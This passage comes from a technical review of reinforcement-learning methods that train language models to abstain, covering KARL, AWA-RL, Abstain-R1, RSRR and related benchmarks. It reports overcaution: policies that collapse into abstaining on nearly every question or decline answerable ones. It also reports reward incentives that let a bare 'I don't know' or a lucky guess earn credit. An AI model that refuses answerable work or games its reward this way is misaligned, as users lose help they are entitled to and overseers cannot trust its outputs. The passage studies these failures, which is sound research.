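With no binary questions, KARL's adaptive reward does little better than the fixed ternary reward, which gave 34.9% correct and 53.6% abstentions. This fits the arithmetic above and suggests that most of KARL's improvement comes from mixing in the binary reward. With only binary questions, the first stage eliminated abstention, so the second stage had none to reinforce. Between these extremes, a 75% share of binary questions unexpectedly produced more abstentions than a 50% share, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

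In January 2026, Liu, Yin and colleagues had found a similar pattern in *BAPO* with agents that search for information before answering. They gave an abstention 0.5 extra points only if no rollout in the group was correct. With this rule alone, a 3B Qwen model abstained on 35.2% of questions and answered 37.8% correctly, compared with 45.1% when they rewarded only correctness.

KARL's full method withholds the bonus until validation accuracy stops rising, unless abstentions fall below 5% of responses. Once accuracy stops rising, it withholds the bonus only on questions where the rollouts still give many different answers. Accuracy recovered to 44.8%, with 16.8% abstentions. Without the 5% safeguard, abstentions disappeared and never returned, as in the all-binary version.

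KARL also needs questions the model can't answer. When Gao and colleagues used KARL to train a model on questions that the original model got right about 90% of the time, the trained model abstained on only 0.5% of test questions and got 51.0% wrong. Training on questions the original model got right about 10% of the time worked almost as well as the standard mixture.

### When one lucky guess makes a question solvable

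A single correct rollout turns every abstention in the group from the best response into one of the worst. The number of rollouts therefore changes what the policy learns, even if its knowledge stays the same.

The third column below estimates how likely the policy must be to answer correctly before training discourages abstaining. The derivation assumes one rollout abstains and the rest attempt an answer, and averages the abstention's GRPO advantage over the possible outcomes. The last column gives the measured results for Llama.

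| Rollouts | Chance that a question with a 5% success rate counts as solvable | Accuracy above which abstaining is discouraged | Correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 33% | 32.2 / 56.8 / 12.0 |
| 8 | 34% | 22% | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 |
| 16 | 56% | 14% | 41.8 / 42.2 / 16.0 |

Increasing the number of rollouts from four to eight reduced abstention sharply, as the estimate predicts, but increasing it to 16 made almost no further difference. The published percentages for four rollouts add up to 101%.

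With a fixed ternary reward, the corresponding threshold is 50% for every group size. KARL's reward tolerates more wrong answers, but only while the policy still attempts most questions. If one rollout attempts an answer and all the others abstain, the two rewards give the same advantages, so both thresholds are 50%. KARL's reward therefore can't get a policy that has nearly stopped answering to start again.

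Guessing is a bigger problem when there are few possible answers. With four options, eight random guesses have a 90% chance of including the right one. For yes/no questions, the chance is 99.6%. KARL trained on open questions, where lucky guesses are much rarer. Its good result on multiple-choice questions doesn't show that the rule would work if the training set included such questions.

Sampling temperature also affects whether a question counts as solvable. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, which KARL used, the policy gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.1. Eight rollouts then have a 57% chance of including the right answer. At a temperature of 0.6, the right answer's probability drops to 0.025 and the chance drops to 18%. With greedy decoding, which Gao and colleagues used for testing, this policy would give the wrong answer every time, so a question can count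 as solvable in training even though the model gets it wrong in testing.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*, use the same test of solvability and acknowledge that it depends on the policy, the group size and the decoding settings. They calculate that after eight failures in a row, the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate is still 31%. It falls to 17% after 16 failures and 4.6% after 64.

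On grade-school mathematics, increasing the group size from 4 to 16 raised the accuracy of REIN's solvability labels from 78.4% to 89.7%. Adding an abstention reward based on those labels reduced a 7B model's wrong answers from 15.2% to 9.2%, while correct answers fell by only 0.3 percentage points. So a rough label can be useful, at least on problems where the model gets most answers right.

*BAPO* resamples only failed groups of rollouts, up to twice each, so a question can have as many as 24 attempts.

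### AWA-RL: a different abstention reward for each question

A yes-or-no label treats a question that the policy answers correctly once in eight tries the same as one it always gets right. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, use a graded estimate instead. Their method from July, abstention-aware reinforcement learning (AWA-RL), trains agents that search Wikipedia. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Before this training, they measure how often an earlier version of the agent answers each question correctly, and then set

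abstention reward = 1 − p^γ,

where p is that success rate, with a minimum of 0.05, and γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. For p = 0.3, the abstention reward is 0.70 at γ = 1 and 0.21 at γ = 0.2. If the agent's success rate hasn't changed, answering is worthwhile above 50% in the first case and above about 25% in the second. At γ = 0, abstaining earns nothing.

A second adjustment depends on the whole batch. The trainer compares the actual abstention rate with the rate that the success estimates imply, and lowers the abstention reward if the agent abstains too often. Suppose the expected rate is 30% and the actual rate is 65%, halfway from 30% to 100%. For the question with p = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, the abstention reward then falls from 0.21 to −0.39, which is below the reward for a wrong answer.

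Under GRPO, the abstention reward has to change sign, because in a group with only errors and abstentions, a smaller positive reward would not slow the drift toward constant abstention. A negative reward reverses the update.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of questions that require combining several facts. Some runs started with a warm-up, in which the model imitated 5,000 searches by a stronger model.

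| Warm-up | Abstention reward | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Fixed at 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
| No | Fixed at 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| No | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% | 29.5% |
| Yes | Fixed at 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Yes | Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Yes | AWA-RL, γ = 0.25 | 50.9% | 22.5% | 26.6% |
| Yes | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

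Without the warm-up, an abstention reward of only 0.05 led the model to abstain almost every time. This is the clearest evidence that a small abstention reward can be as dangerous as a large one. Declining is also much easier than completing a search, which probably speeds up the shift to constant abstention.

After the warm-up, abstention was 44.1% even with a fixed reward of 0.8. AWA-RL's advantage was also smaller. At γ = 0.25, it gave 2.1 points more correct answers and 0.7 points fewer wrong ones than the fixed reward of 0.2. AWA-RL therefore helps mainly by making training possible when the agent starts out weak, though a warm-up achieves much of the same effect.

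AWA-RL's estimates are more detailed than KARL's, but they don't change as the agent learns. The batch adjustment corrects the overall abstention rate, but it doesn't update the estimates for questions the agent has since learned to answer. Computing the estimates also takes an extra pass through the training data. Zhang, Fan and colleagues warn that an agent trained this way may decline more questions about minority cultures or in less common languages, because models tend to be less accurate on them.

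Two other methods adapt the advantage instead of the reward. TIAR, by Pan and colleagues, reweights the advantage by how difficult the question is for the policy. UCPO, which Zhang and colleagues retrained as a baseline for their filters, dynamically calculates the advantage of abstaining instead of normalizing a fixed reward of zero.

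## Abstain-R1: questions that cannot be answered as asked

Whether a model should answer a hard question depends on how likely it is to get it right, but nobody can answer a question that rests on a false premise or leaves out essential information. *Abstain-R1* (Zhai, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a problem that asks for x² + y, where x is a positive number satisfying cos(arctan(x)) = x. A good student can work out x² but not x² + y, because the problem never defines y.

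No answer to such a question can be correct, so abstaining is best whenever errors are penalized. The trainer also doesn't have to estimate what the policy knows. Researchers usually make these questions by altering answerable ones, so they know in advance which questions are unanswerable. These labels stay valid as the policy learns, unlike the fixed knowledge labels that Wei and colleagues tried in TruthRL. But the policy may learn to recognize how altered questions are written instead of noticing what is missing.

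### What AbstentionBench found

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, first released in June 2025, tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. They sorted the questions into six kinds:

- nobody knows the answer
- the question assumes something false
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
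- the accompanying facts lack a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight when the dose is 5 mg per kilogram
- the user's meaning is unclear

The third kind is a partial exception, since someone with newer information could answer these questions. Abstention here includes asking for clarification or pointing out the problem. A small Llama model classified whether each response qualified, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

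Results ranged from near-perfect abstention on one set of unknowable questions to almost none on medical cases with missing details. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. Kirichenko and colleagues compared only two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science. Giving one of the reasoning models more tokens to reason with raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

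Both of those models learned to reason by imitating worked solutions. Tülu 3 provides more direct evidence about reinforcement learning, because its developers published a checkpoint after each training stage. Imitation and preference training raised abstention on most kinds of question, but abstention then fell during the RLVR stage.

### What later tests found

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, September 2026) confirmed the pattern across six model families. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions in four of the six families were better at abstaining. All the reasoning models also did worse than the 83 people in a comparison experiment. The models typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, but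 then continued.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this failure in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected missing information in 52.9% of unanswerable questions but abstained on only 21.1%. GRPO with a simple reward for abstaining on such questions raised abstention to 63.6%. Their own method makes the model state whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. With this method, the model abstained on 72.4% of unanswerable questions, including nearly all of those where it had detected missing information. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 97.5% to 93.4%.

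Some newer models do much better. *EarthRecord*, a November 2026 test of agents that study satellite images, lets them answer "insufficient evidence" to any question. Ten models each gave that answer in at least 30 of the 36 runs where it was correct. Claude Opus 5.5 gave it in 35 of those runs, and in only 4.2% of runs on questions that require recognizing something in an image. GPT-6 Astra gave it in all 36, but also in 38.8% of the recognition runs, usually without looking at an image. A high abstention rate on unanswerable questions is therefore hard to interpret without the rate on answerable ones.

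*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) compares how often models abstain on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with and without a correct option. Replacing the correct option with a wrong one raised abstention by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points across eight current models. With the correct option present, their abstention rates already ranged from 0% to 63%. Most of the difference between models therefore came from their general tendency to abstain and had little to do with whether a correct answer was available.

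Prompts can change how often a model abstains. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a defensive prompt raised GPT 5.4 Mini's abstention rate on flawed instructions for robots from about 12% to 82%.

### The hallucination tax

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested what happens when RLVR uses only answerable problems. They trained four small models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt told the model to put "I don't know" in a box if it didn't know the answer, but that answer never earned a reward. On unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%. The other three models ended at 1% or less.

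Song and colleagues then had OpenAI's o3-mini make problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition or making it vague. In a manual check, 87% of its changes worked as intended. They replaced 10% of the training problems with altered versions and gave 1 point for a correct answer to an answerable problem, 1 for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for standard training and the second is for training with the 10% mixture.

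| Model | Abstained, unanswerable word problems | Abstained, altered competition problems | Correct, MATH-500 | Correct, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% / 81% | 1% / 73% | 70% / 70% | 55% / 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% / 85% | 2% / 90% | 72% / 72% | 57% / 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% / 79% | 0% / 75% | 43% / 40% | 15% / 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% / 4% | 0% / 1% | 70% / 70% | 57% / 47% |

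The mixture worked for three of the four models. The 1.5B model needed 30% unanswerable problems to reach an average abstention rate of about 90%, probably because it almost never produced an abstention that training could reinforce. Song and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minimal, which is truer of MATH-500 than of AMC 2023. With 50% unanswerable problems, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

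The training also increased abstention on factual questions. On SelfAware, a set of unanswerable questions such as where all aliens are located, Qwen2.5-7B abstained 94% of the time with the mixture and 1% without it. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the models reason about the limits of their knowledge. But all their answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that declined every factual question would have done just as well.

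### A reward for naming what is missing

With the reward used by Song and colleagues, the phrase "I don't know" earns full credit by itself, so a policy can learn it as an empty formula. Zhai, Liang and Kang reserve most of the credit for a follow-up that identifies the problem, such as asking what y stands for. Their reward gives 1 point for using the required tags and box, plus the following:

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
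|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | none |
| Any other answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", without the right explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |

A small verifier model compares the explanation with a reference. On an answerable question, "I don't know" is penalized more than a wrong answer, however difficult the question is. Reinforced Hesitation does the reverse. The policy therefore has to judge whether the question has an answer, not whether it can find that answer.

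Suppose the policy would answer an answerable question correctly half the time. If it can't explain what is missing, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering only when the chance that the question is unanswerable exceeds 83%. If it can explain what is missing, the threshold falls to 60%.

Zhai, Liang and colleagues explain on an earlier project page that they introduced the −1 penalty because, without it, the policy soon abstained on nearly every question. In the published version, about 30% of the reinforcement learning questions are unanswerable. With that mixture and no penalty, a policy that always replied with a bare "I don't know" would earn 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 points on average, more than one that always answered with below 13% accuracy on the answerable questions. With the penalty, always replying "I don't know" would earn −0.61.

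The published method starts with supervised training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 examples. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reasoning and responses for questions from AbstentionBench. The method then uses GRPO to train the model on Song and colleagues' altered mathematics problems and the answerable originals of those problems, with reference explanations added.

The main test, Abstain-Test, has about 2,900 questions from the same sources as the training data. In the table, "needless" abstentions are those on answerable questions. The last column is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained and correctly explained the problem.

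| Model | Correct, answerable | Needless abstentions | Abstained, unanswerable | Abstained and explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, untrained | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Supervised training only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| GRPO only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Both, no reward for explanations | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| Both, no unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
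| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

The untrained model abstained twice as often on answerable questions as on unanswerable ones. Abstain-R1 abstained more often on the unanswerable ones, and it explained what was wrong with them more often than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. Zhai and colleagues' conclusion that the method preserves performance on answerable questions is true in comparison with the untrained model. However, training without unanswerable questions gave 10 points higher accuracy and almost no needless abstentions.

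Without supervised training, the policy still learned to abstain but explained the problem correctly in only 13% of its abstentions, compared with 81% for the full method. The untrained model gave a correct explanation for only 0.6% of unanswerable questions, so GRPO rarely had one to reinforce. Removing the reward for explanations mattered less than removing the supervised examples, lowering the last column by only 5 points.

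Prompting can also achieve much of the effect. With five worked examples in the prompt, the untrained 3B model abstained on 59.2% of unanswerable questions and explained the problem in 44.4%. The larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, prompted the same way, reached 66.2% and 60.1%.

"I don't know" may not be the most useful reply, even with an explanation. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a model 1 point if it asks for the missing fact, 0.6 if it gives a formula that leaves the fact as a variable, and 0.3 if it abstains. The model loses 0.3 points if it invents an assumption and states it, and 1 point if it invents a value without saying so. On their own benchmark, which scores the same kinds of behaviour, Qwen3-14B scored 57.2 with this reward and 49.4 with plain "I don't know" training. Reinforcement learning on answerable problems alone had lowered its score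 from 29.2 to 5.3.

### Questions about dates and supplied documents

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained models on TimeQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time. For one question, about who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, GPT-4o named a husband even though she had none at the time.

The reward gives 0.5 points for correct format and 1 point for responding "No Answer" to an unanswerable question. An answer to an answerable question earns up to 2 points, with 1 for an exact match and up to 1 for overlap with the reference wording. Errors and needless abstentions earn only the format points.

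What the policy learned depended on the share of unanswerable questions. At the original 12.4%, it largely ignored abstention, while at 50% it always abstained. Leaving format aside, always abstaining earns 0.124 points per question at the 12.4% share, so it beats always answering only if answers to answerable questions average below 0.14 points. At 50%, it earns 0.5 points per question, and those answers would have to average more than 1 point for always answering to do better. Song and colleagues also used a 50% mixture without such a collapse, so the outcome also depends on whether the policy learns to tell the two kinds of question apart before it settles into always answering or always abstaining.

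Reinforcement learning on the original mixture, after a supervised start, made a 1.5B Qwen model better than GPT-4o on exact matches, by 3.5 points on the easier questions and 5.8 on the harder ones. Training failed without the supervised start. Compared with supervised training alone, adding reinforcement learning made the model correctly abstain more often on the easier questions, but on the harder ones it also made the model answer many more questions that had no answer.

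In *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026) use PPO to train Llama-3.2-3B to reply "NO-RES" when the supplied documents don't answer a question. They call their method Reward Shaping for Refusal and Reasoning (RSRR). To make a question unanswerable, they replace every relevant document with others that a keyword search ranks highly for the same question.

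The correct reply earns a bonus that grows from 3 to 7 points during training, and any other reply loses the same amount. A correct format earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. A separate reward model scores general quality. The distinctive part is a relevance reward:

relevance reward = relevance of the model's reasoning − relevance of the best single document.

A ranking model scores how relevant the reasoning and each document are to the question. The reward is positive only if the reasoning scores higher than every document, which should favour reasoning that combines evidence from several of them. Reasoning that just restates the question might also score well.

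Without the relevance reward, the trained model correctly declined 94.6% of unanswerable questions on average over four datasets, but it also declined 35.9% of questions whose documents contained the answer. With the reward, these rates fell to 90.3% and 28.2%, and accuracy with the right documents rose from 48.5% to 54.4%. The untrained model declined only 9.9% of answerable questions, so both trained versions abstained too much.

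### Missing information or a familiar style?

Artificial unanswerable questions can contain cues that reveal they are unanswerable. *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025) describes this problem in SQuAD 2.0, a widely used reading test, where many unanswerable questions have distinctive features such as a jumble of names from the text. A model that relied on such cues would do well on questions made the same way and worse on others.

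The table compares performance on the training sources with performance on new datasets. The gap is the abstention rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones, so abstaining more often on everything does not increase it. Arrows show the change from the untrained model to the trained one.

| Method and test | Abstained, unanswerable | Abstained, answerable | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
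| Abstain-R1, Abstain-Test (training sources) | 9.4% → 68.1% | 18.8% → 20.4% | −9.4 → 47.7 |
| Abstain-R1, Abstain-QA (new) | 30.0% → 40.1% | 15.3% → 16.8% | 14.7 → 23.3 |
| RSRR, BeerQA (training source) | 68.3% → 95.8% | 7.5% → 8.8% | 60.8 → 87.0 |
| RSRR, BioASQ (new) | 48.3% → 69.9% | 12.3% → 18.0% | 36.0 → 51.9 |
| RSRR, PubMedQA (new) | 72.3% → 96.2% | 10.8% → 31.6% | 61.5 → 64.6 |
| RSRR, StrategyQA (new) | 61.7% → 99.3% | 9.2% → 54.6% | 52.5 → 44.7 |

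For Abstain-R1, the gap grew by 57 points on its training sources but by 9 on the new test. For RSRR, it grew by 26 points on BeerQA and by 16 and 3 on the two biomedical sets. It shrank by 8 on StrategyQA, where the documents often only imply the answer. Some of the skill therefore transferred to new questions, but much of the apparent improvement on them came from declining more often.

Transfer was worst for the model that Zhou, Jin and colleagues trained, which almost stopped abstaining outside its training task. Before training, it abstained on 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable SQuAD questions, but also on 1,047 answerable ones. After reinforcement learning on the easier TimeQA questions, it abstained on 11 of the unanswerable SQuAD questions and 4 of the answerable ones.

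Abstain-R1's explanations are the best evidence that it does more than react to odd wording, since a model that did only that would struggle to say which fact is missing. But the 81% success rate comes from questions that resemble its training data, and Abstain-QA has no reference explanations to check against.

A stricter test uses pairs of nearly identical questions, one solvable and one not. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) creates such pairs by deleting a single example from each language puzzle, which makes it unsolvable. If a model abstains only on the unsolvable version, it must be responding to the missing example, because the style is the same in both.
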